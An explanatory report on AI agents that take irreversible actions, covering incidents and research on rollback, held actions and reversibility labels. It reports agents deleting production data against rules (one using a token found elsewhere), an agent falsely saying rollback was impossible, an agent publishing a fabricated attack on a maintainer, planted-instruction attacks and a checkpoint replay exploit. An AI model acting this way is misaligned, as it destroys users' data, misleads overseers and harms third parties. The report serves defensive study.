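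California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the claim that there was "no ability to roll back the changes", although it also mentioned that Replit had backups. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from those with live data. The evidence for the agent's false answer comes from Lemkin's posts.

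People can make similar mistakes about recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. This matched Railway's documentation, but the company later recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion. The earlier customer's data may have been missing from the disaster backups, or the employee may have described what the API was meant to do without checking what copies remained.

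### What the agents' explanations are worth

After the deletions, the agents in all three cases wrote messages that readers took for confessions. Replit's agent called its action "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this as the agent admitting fault "on the record, in writing".

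These messages are weak evidence of why the agents acted. Like an agent's statement that it has cancelled a payment, they come from the model's context, which by then includes the user's complaint, the rules and the commands that the agent ran. The model can compare the commands with the rules and list the violations without any record of why the agent ran them. The explanation may still be right. The PocketOS agent's model plausibly treated the volume as part of the staging environment because it was working there. The command that Railway received is much better evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show the reason for the action.

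Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't show whether the instruction was still in the agent's context. Yue believes compaction had removed it, in which case the model may have picked up the instruction from her question. If it was still there, her explanation of the incident is wrong.

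The agent also promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK. Such a promise has no effect on later sessions unless the software stores it and gives it to the model again. Even then, it would be another instruction of the kind that had just failed.

### An article that its subject could not withdraw

Yue could reach the computer running her agent, but Scott Shambaugh had no control over the agent that wrote about him and did not know who did. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to be involved in each contribution.

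The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied to the closed request with a link to the article, so others in the discussion could read it.

No AI company could simply switch the agent off, because OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever was running the agent to contact him. He also compiled its public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. In a later post, he reported that this activity continued day and night for 59 hours and that the agent published the article eight hours in.

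Within those 59 hours the agent also published an apology, a form of compensation, but it left the article up. Taking the article down might not have removed every copy. In *Two Hours of War*, a second article about the dispute, the agent recorded that it had saved a post in two folders because it was unsure which one its website used (Rathbun, 2026), so anyone removing that post would have had to check both.

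The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, so nobody has been able to verify the statement that Shambaugh published. In it, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went out. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". The agent then kept running until six days after the article appeared. If the statement is true, the one person who could have stopped the agent knew that something had gone wrong and left it running.

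Taking the article down could not reverse all its consequences. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is one person's impression, but it shows that some readers found the accusations convincing. According to *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the security company Sysdig's community forum, the article later came down but its text was still available elsewhere.

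The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew its report and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. Deleting every copy of the agent's article would not have removed these quotations, because they were not in it. Shambaugh also found that the withdrawal led some people to assume the underlying story was false, and he asked Ars Technica to restore the text and explain exactly what had been wrong with it.

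Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported on 21 February that the agent would stop all activity and that the operator was deleting the virtual machine and server it had run on. Deleting them would stop the agent permanently but could also destroy records of the instructions it had received. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that at least its public activity would remain available. The public record does not establish who decided to publish the article. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

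## 2024 to 2026: software that holds back irreversible actions until the task is settled

The PocketOS agent's deletion command skipped the 48-hour wait that applied on Railway's website. Since 2024 researchers have designed software that adds a similar wait on the agent's side. It sits between the model and its tools, lets reversible actions through, and holds the rest until the whole task has succeeded. Gray's 1981 rule for databases worked the same way, but the new software has to apply it to outside services that were not designed for it.

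Such software is rare. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, about 6%, and its section on the subject is titled "Rollback: the rarest capability". The percentage is only a rough guide, because the survey covers only a selection of research on agents with lasting memory.

### Undo and damage confinement

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for giving language-model agents an undo function. They argued that a person can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so an agent should often act first and let a person check afterwards. This is safe only if the person can reverse a bad result or if the possible damage is small enough to accept. They call the second condition damage confinement.

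What Patil and colleagues' software can undo depends on its access. With full control of a file system or database, it can go back to an earlier version. In Gmail it has only the user's access, but it could save a copy of an email before deleting it and put the copy back later. They also count deleting a Slack message as an undo, although someone may already have read it.

For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's permissions. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, at the risk of a wrong address, but not use a bank account. These limits work, but an agent that isn't allowed to send email can't do a job that requires it. Checking an action afterwards is also too late for a sent email or a completed transfer. Patil and colleagues warn that feedback may arrive late, after other changes have built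 up on top of a mistake.

### Reversing the work of several agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to tasks shared by several agents. Sagas are a 1987 method that pairs each step with another step that compensates for it. Suppose one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. If the airline cancels the flight, the hotel booking may stay in place because neither agent connects the two. A single agent might make the same mistake if the earlier booking has dropped out of its context.

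SagaLLM records each step, the compensating action that would reverse it and the steps that depend on it. It stores each dependency as (*oᵢ*, *oⱼ*, *cᵢⱼ*), meaning that step *j* depends on step *i* under condition *c*. When a step fails, SagaLLM follows these dependencies to find the affected steps and runs their compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if a flight booking failed, it would cancel the related hotel and train bookings.

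SagaLLM can reverse only what the airline, hotel or other provider allows. As in any saga, a cancellation fee or a lost sale remains after compensation, so Chang and Geng's description of the result as a "coherently compensated return to the original state" is too strong.

Reversal is easier when the operator owns everything that the agent changes. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep cloud services running, cites Stratus, a multi-agent system that does this work. Such agents mostly change settings on their operator's own machines, so the operator can usually restore the old settings. But customers' requests may have failed while the wrong settings were in use, and restoring the old ones doesn't undo those failures.

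The data-analysis agent built for *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) has a similar advantage. It adds each round of work to its workspace only after checking it and discards rounds that fail. For agents in general, Sun and colleagues promise only that the software will roll back or compensate for "recoverable effects", which does not help with an email that somebody has read.

### The three effect classes in Atomix

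Most agent software treats an action as finished when the tool replies. If an agent emails a travel confirmation and the flight booking then fails, the email has already been sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software of the same name that separates running a tool from settling its effect. The software groups actions that must succeed or fail together into a transaction and decides at the end whether the transaction commits or aborts.

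Every tool call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code that a developer writes for the tool. The adapter identifies what the call will affect and assigns the effect to a class.

| Class | Examples | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Database changes, refundable bookings | The tool runs at once | The effect becomes final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
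| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Emails, money transfers, physical actions | Atomix holds the call | Atomix releases the call | Atomix discards the call |

Outsiders can see and act on a "reversible" effect before Atomix compensates for it, as they can in a saga. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that Atomix can work with providers that have not changed their own systems.

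Atomix also offers an optional fourth class for payment services that accept idempotency keys. It runs these payments at once, like reversible actions, but without a special compensating action. This seems risky, because the key can't cancel a payment. A developer who wants to be able to stop a payment should put it in the irreversible class.

### A travel booking in Atomix

The main example in *Atomix* is an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation. The booking goes through these steps:

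1. The software opens a transaction and gives it a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work.
2. The agent makes the reservations. They run at once, and the providers return real confirmations.
3. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
4. Once no call is still running, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent's steps) seals the transaction. Nobody can add anything to it after that, and if a tool reports a new effect anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction.
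5. Atomix checks whether the transaction may commit.
6. If it may, Atomix makes the reservations final and sends the email. Otherwise it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Sealing is necessary because Atomix cannot determine whether a group of actions is ready while more actions could be added to it. Even a complete group may conflict with other work. For example, another agent might be changing the same hotel reservation, and the email would then confirm details that are about to become wrong.

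The commit rule deals with this. Let R(T) be everything that transaction T has read or affected, and let e(T) be the highest epoch among those reads and effects. Each resource r, such as the hotel reservation, has a frontier, a number that shows how far the work on it has got. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to a value e only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has finished. T may commit only when

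frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

For example, suppose the travel booking has e(T) = 7, and another agent's transaction with epoch 5 is still changing the hotel reservation.

| Resource | Frontier | Has it reached 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight reservation | 7 | Yes |
| Hotel reservation | 5 | No |
| Car reservation | 7 | Yes |
| Mailbox | 7 | Yes |

The booking has to wait, and the email stays on hold. When the other transaction finishes, the orchestrator can raise the hotel's frontier to 7. The booking never waits for itself, because raising a frontier to 7 depends only on epochs below 7.

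The other agent may have changed the reservation in the meantime. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource. If the number has risen since the booking read it, Atomix aborts the booking and retries with current information. The developer can also add a final check, such as a rule that no trip may cost more than £2,000.

Mohammadi and colleagues do not list a stop order from the user among the causes of an abort, but a developer could connect a stop button to the abort function. If the user pressed it before the commit, Atomix would discard the email and cancel the reservations.

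### Clean, leaked and unresolved

After an abort, Atomix labels the outcome of each effect.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean | The compensating action succeeded |
| Leaked | An irreversible action went out before the decision to abort |
| Unresolved | The compensating action failed, did not exist, or left a cost behind |
| Partial-commit | Atomix released one held action, and a later one in the same transaction failed |

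Suppose the agent reserves a hotel and a car, and the flight booking fails. Atomix cancels the car without charge, and that outcome is labelled "clean". It also cancels the hotel, but the hotel charges a £20 fee, so that outcome is labelled "unresolved". A room that Atomix failed to cancel would have the same label, so the person in charge can't tell from the label whether the firm owes the fee or still has a room it doesn't want.

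Mohammadi and colleagues tested the labels by making compensating actions fail at random. In 600 trials at a failure rate of 30%, Atomix labelled 557 transactions clean, and all 557 were. With the labelling turned off, the software reported all 600 as clean, although 36 were not.

The partial-commit label covers a problem that Atomix can't prevent. Suppose an agent has to pay deposits to a villa owner and a boat-hire firm through two different payment companies, and the customer wants both bookings or neither. Atomix can hold both payments until everything else is ready, but then it has to release them one after the other. If the villa payment goes through first and the second company refuses every attempt, the customer has paid the villa deposit but has no boat.

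Even when irreversible actions are held until the task is settled, one payment can go out and another fail once they are released. This is the old problem of a process with two pivots, meaning steps that can fail but can't be undone once they succeed. Two-phase commit would avoid it, but ordinary web services and mail servers don't support two-phase commit, and software on the agent's side can't add it for them. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which payment went out and which failed.

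### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with other methods on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customers' orders. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and made each tool call fail with a fixed probability. In some of these failures, the tool did its work but the reply never arrived. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no stray effects, duplicates or failed compensations.

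A separate test gave each method 500 emails that it should not send, for example because a tool had failed or the email contained outdated information.

| Method | How it works | Clean success with 30% faults | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Holds irreversible actions until commit | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | Restores the agent's saved state and repeats the calls | 53% | 200 |
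| Saga | Compensates after a failure | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Reserves first, then confirms or cancels | 3% | 0 |
| Lock and log | Locks resources and logs changes so that it can undo them | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | Runs every call directly | 0% | 500 |

With no faults, the agent succeeded 60% of the time on ten tasks under Atomix, so most of the failures at the 30% rate probably happened because the tasks were hard. Two other methods in the comparison scored 3% and 7%.

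Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay in 16, which is a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each with 10% faults, where Atomix succeeded in 59% of runs and checkpoint replay in 54%. Atomix has an advantage with emails, because checkpoint replay may send an email again when it repeats the calls.

Atomix also sent all 500 emails in a parallel test where sending was correct, so it was not blocking everything. It sent no wrong emails in 500 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Try-confirm-cancel and lock and log did equally well, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. They estimate that try-confirm-cancel needs about 50 lines of code per tool, lock and log 30, and Atomix 17.

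These results depend on three assumptions. Every call that changes something must pass through an adapter, the adapters' information must be correct, and the orchestrator must not raise a frontier too early. When the researchers deliberately raised the frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed in the wrong order, and when they never raised it, all 200 waited.

Atomix is also a prototype of about 2,000 lines of code that runs as one program on one computer. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim it would prevent duplicates across several machines that can crash separately.

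### Checking what an action would reveal

The commit rule ensures that an action no longer conflicts with earlier work, but not that the action is a good idea. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions whose content was invalid, but committed none of them when a suitable final check was added.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on such checks. It describes an agent investigating a computer failure. The agent reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they may disclose the key. A filter that searches the message for the exact key could miss it if the summary changed its form.

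The Cordon software keeps changes to local files in a separate copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each later result, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log files. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole chain against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. A transaction may commit only if it passes this check, its external actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local changes. If a developer made a stop order count as a change of intent, everything in the outbox would fail the check.

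After a crash, Cordon leaves any waiting actions in the outbox. It does not resend an action it had already dispatched without evidence that the first attempt failed. It marks doubtful cases for review or compensation.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that would each lead to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the design works as intended but is little evidence of how it would handle risks they did not foresee.

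The checks did not noticeably reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On a selection of τ-bench tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to chance.

### Agents that repeat a payment after a restart

Software can hold a payment correctly, release it once, and still pay twice if somebody later restores the agent from a checkpoint. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob:

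1. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent generates a reference number and makes the transfer.
3. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a faulty answer, and the agent crashes.
4. The software restores the checkpoint, so the agent's context no longer contains the transfer.
5. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number.

If an agent pays Bob $500, crashes, and then requests the payment again, Bob receives $1,000. An idempotency key would normally prevent the second payment, but here the second request carries a different key. An ordinary program repeats its request exactly, whereas a language model writes a new one, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at the settings meant to make it repeatable. Bob could crash the agent on purpose and collect another $500 each time.

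Zheng and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simulated bank that rejected duplicate reference numbers. A second payment went through in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. They also found that none of 12 widely used agent frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token for it. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment before it used the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both trials where the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

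ACRFence would log every irreversible call outside the agent's saved state. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier reply without making the call. In the example, the agent would get its receipt and Bob would get nothing more.
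- If the call differs in substance, for instance because it names another recipient, the software blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new line of work.
- If the call would reuse a spent permission, the software warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but had not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often its comparison would go wrong. It might let a duplicate through, or it might block a payment the user wants, because a second $500 that the user owes Bob looks much like an accidental repeat.

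Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) places its own system, REMIT, in the same family as ACRFence. It also describes SoundGate, a separate system that tests whether an agent program's "stop" prevents effects that outsiders can see, and repairs the program if it does not.

*DART* (2026) checks that a rollback is compatible with the work that has to stay in place before allowing it. Suppose an agent calculates a price, and a later step that relies on that price has already committed. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint before the calculation would leave the later step without a basis.

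### Objections

A wrong label can defeat the safeguard. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the emails in their test, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong ones. In another test, listing too few of the resources that a call affected led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while listing too many caused more waiting but no conflicts. Developers can err on the side of caution by treating every unlabelled tool as irreversible and relaxing the label once they have checked what the tool does. Someone still has to supply reliable labels, and a tool's own maker may describe it wrongly.

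Calls can also bypass the layer. A layer that covered only the agent's official database tool would not have held back the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that command with a token it had found elsewhere. To close such routes, Cordon runs commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that blocks network access by default. It also either rejects tools that cannot describe their effects or records them as outside its protection. Patil and colleagues suggest giving the model a dummy key in place of the real one. Neither measure helps much if the agent can read a file containing a real key and the network is open.

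Holding back actions takes time. Atomix's own computing adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a second per step, but an email must wait for the rest of its transaction, which could take hours. An agent that hangs can also delay other work on the same resources until the software stops waiting for it. Approvals add further delay. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a user had to approve the risky steps.

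Mohammadi and colleagues advise limiting each transaction to the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together. Held actions can then run sooner, but the user has less time to cancel everything. A payment with a deadline may need to go out before the rest of the task is finished.

Holding back actions is harder when a task can't continue without a real reply. An agent that emails a supplier for a quotation needs the answer before it can place an order, so the software can't hold the email until the end of the task. Gray's rule had the same limit. The developer can split the task into two transactions, so that the first ends by sending the email and the second starts when the supplier answers. Stopping the agent during the second transaction can cancel the order but not the enquiry. For a purchase, the agent may be able to make a refundable reservation first and pay at the end.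 The developer should also make sure that the agent doesn't mistake "queued" for "sent" and tell the user that an email has gone out while the software is still holding it.

The tests are artificial. Mohammadi and colleagues chose fault rates to stress the methods, not to match real conditions, and they wrote their own versions of the competing methods instead of running commercial products. The results also depended on the pattern of faults. With independent faults at a rate of 10%, the agent had a clean success rate of 73% with Atomix and 27% with no protection. When the faults came in bursts, at a slightly higher overall rate, the figures were 67% and 60%. An outage at a real provider probably looks more like a burst, so the benefit for ordinary recovery may be much smaller than in the headline figures. The email result depends less on the fault rate, because a correctly labelled email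 cannot go out before the commit, whatever goes wrong elsewhere in the task.

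## 2018 to 2026: declaring what cannot be undone and reporting what happened

Atomix holds back an email only if a developer has labelled the email tool as irreversible, so someone has to work out beforehand which effects of each action cannot be undone. Users need the same information when they approve an action. If they later try to stop it, they also need an accurate report of what happened.

### Penalising lost options

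One early way of measuring irreversibility was designed for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent receives a reward for reaching its goal, and if the reward depends only on speed, it may break a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed deducting a penalty for the options that each action closes off. Let *s* be the state of the world after the action, and *s*′ the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at that step. In its simplest form the penalty is

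*d* = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

*N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The agent's reward falls by β*d*, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

In one of their test worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. Suppose this world had 20 states, and pushing the box into the corner put 10 of them out of reach, while pushing it to the right put only 2 out of reach. The penalties would be 0.5 and 0.1, so with a large enough β the agent would take the longer route. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to *s*′. It gave both pushes the maximum penalty, because an agent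 that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of it.

The method has to calculate how reachable every state is from every other, which is practical only in very small worlds. Nobody could list all the states a supplier's business might be in after receiving £4,800. The penalty can also have side effects. When it was based on a comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions led the agent to disable its off switch.

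### What MCP's tool annotations leave out

Software for language-model agents mostly relies on people to declare what each tool does. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, a developer can attach four hints to a tool. The hints date from March 2025, and each defaults to the most cautious value (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

| Hint | What the developer declares | Default if the developer leaves it out |
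|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool changes anything | It does |
| Destructive | Whether its changes may destroy something or only add | They may destroy something |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It is not |
| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does |

A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But "destructive" is a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates. A developer could correctly mark an email tool as non-destructive, because sending an email only adds a message to somebody's inbox. Deleting a file counts as destructive even if the firm can restore it from a copy in a minute.

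The hints don't specify which action would reverse a call, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains available. They also describe a tool as a whole, so a booking tool that sells both refundable and nonrefundable rooms has one set of hints for both. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists as an open question whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next.

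A hint may also be false. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it cannot trust. The developers answered in March 2026 that clients should use hints for prompts and displays and rely on firmer controls, such as sandboxes, for guarantees. At that time, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

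### Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?*, the preprint by Waghmare and Sufi from November 2026, proposes a more detailed set of labels called Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What recovery would take | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
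| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing somebody's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for it | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act without a person |

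R1 requires all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for restoration (a full record, the authority to write it back and no outside observer). An audit log may meet only the first. A firm can move some actions into R1 by saving a copy beforehand. If the software can't confirm that the copy exists, the action stays in its stricter class.

A program that uses no language model assigns the class by looking up the tool and the details of the call. When a call has several effects, the most severe one determines its class. A call that the program doesn't recognise counts as R4. A firm may lower other classes if it records a reason, but it may not lower the class of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

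Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry of draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything have the most severe label, R4. This share is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because agents may use the read-only tools far more often.

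### How reliable the labels are

To compare the registry with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with outside parties became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with hints they could verify, 363 got the same class both ways. For the other 118, the class from the hints was more severe in 85 cases and milder in 33.

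Some of these differences were unavoidable. No combination of hints means "compensable", so all 13 comparable R2 tools were labelled differently. Using the hints instead of the registry's labels would change whether the user gets an approval prompt for 61 tools, adding a prompt for 41 and removing one for 20. These differences show that the two systems express different things, but not which is right, because the registry's labels are drafts.

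Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence, and his ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the other 148, or 51%. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for 6. He agreed least often with the R1 labels, accepting only one of the registry's 31.

This was a weak test because the only reviewer, Sufi, is a coauthor and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Some proposals were wrong, including one that put a browser tool in R0 although the tool can write its output to a file. Much of the disagreement was about scope, such as whether to count a notification that a change happens to trigger. Still, a developer should be wary of an R1 label until someone has tried the recovery.

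### Recovery that destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi ran some recovery tests themselves. In one set, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the software tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| Method | The later edit was in another paragraph | The later edit was on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the later work | Erased the later work |
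| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work | Left the file alone |

Each result held for all four test files. Restoring the saved copy gave back the exact original, so a check that only compared the file with the original would have passed. The same problem occurred in a database test. The agent created a table, somebody added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed the row. A saga can avoid this when the data is numeric, but text needs a merge, and sometimes a person has to decide.

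In other cases, whether recovery worked depended on details that a single label for the whole tool would miss. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored drafts from an editor with formatting. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails.

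### POLAR's search for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each planned series of tool calls between 0 and 1. A person first lists which other action would reverse the changes each tool makes. The software then works backwards through the planned calls, looks for a reversing action for each, and scores every step.

| What the list contains for the step | Score |
|---|---|
| An action that reverses it exactly | *w* |
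| An action that reverses it under some condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| An action that compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| A note that the step uses something up for good | 0 |
| A note that the step has an effect outside the system | 0 |

*w* is the list author's confidence in the entry. A plan's score is that of its weakest step, and the software rejects any plan that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent plans to change a flight seat, which scores 0.99, and book a hotel room. If *w* is 0.95 for the room and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the room scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The plan therefore also scores 0.855 and may go ahead. If the agent adds an email to a client, the plan's score drops to 0.

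Scoring by the weakest step works well for a single irreversible action, but it doesn't add up small losses, so ten rooms with a fee each get the same score as one. Krakovna and colleagues had raised a similar objection to older measures, which penalised an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but most did worse on the shop tasks, where POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

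Even the airline gains may have come mostly from refusing changes rather than from the search. The researchers tried a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline list contains none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The software also never carried out the reversing actions it found, so a high score shows only that the list contains a way to reverse a change.

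### What to tell the user before an action

A label such as R4 is useful to software but doesn't give a user enough information to decide. A sample confirmation request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) reads "Delete 3 files?" and accepts true or false, without specifying whether the files go to a bin or how long they stay there. The prompt in POLAR's optional confirmation mode, "Do you confirm? (yes/no)", is even vaguer. In that mode the software first searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent, so a "yes" to an earlier question might count as approval.

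A useful prompt would show the user what becomes final and when, and what they could do afterwards. These details are quite different for the three actions in the small-firm example.

| Action | What becomes final | When | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the notice | Outsiders can read and copy it | As soon as the page is up | Take it down or correct it, though copies may remain |
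| Pay £4,800 | The supplier has the money | When the bank accepts the payment, usually within seconds | Ask the supplier for a refund |
| Email the client | The client has the message | Ten seconds after the email enters its hold | Send a correction |

The payment prompt could read: "Pay £4,800 to this supplier now? You can't cancel once the bank accepts the payment, usually within seconds. After that, only the supplier can return the money." It should also display the supplier's name, the account and the invoice number. The July 2026 MCP specification recommends showing users the details of a call before it goes out, mainly to prevent data leaks, but this also gives them a chance to notice a wrong amount.

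### Approval fatigue

People who get too many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which is easiest to see outside AI. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Some overrides were justified because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but a third of Firefox's. The browsers had different users as well as different warnings, but the gap suggests that people do not ignore all warnings at the same rate.

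Waghmare and Sufi's replay gives an idea of how many approval prompts an agent might produce. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and worked out where different policies would have required approval. In 1,209 of the runs, the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949, somebody had planted malicious instructions in the data. They could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

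| Policy | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

With session tracking, once the agent has read any data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught all 11 extra attack actions because it counted fetching a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted fetching as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions caught fell back to 18.

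Reversibility Classes did not reduce the number of prompts. The replay produced 1,904 prompts in 1,209 runs, or about 1.6 per task, so a person who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would get about 31 prompts. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. The runs were recordings and nobody answered the prompts, so the replay can't show whether people would have read them or refused the harmful actions.

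The MCP developers report that people who build autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want more detailed hints. Each view is reasonable for some actions. Asking for confirmation adds little when a sandbox can contain the action, such as an edit to a local file, but a sandbox can't reverse a payment the agent is allowed to make.

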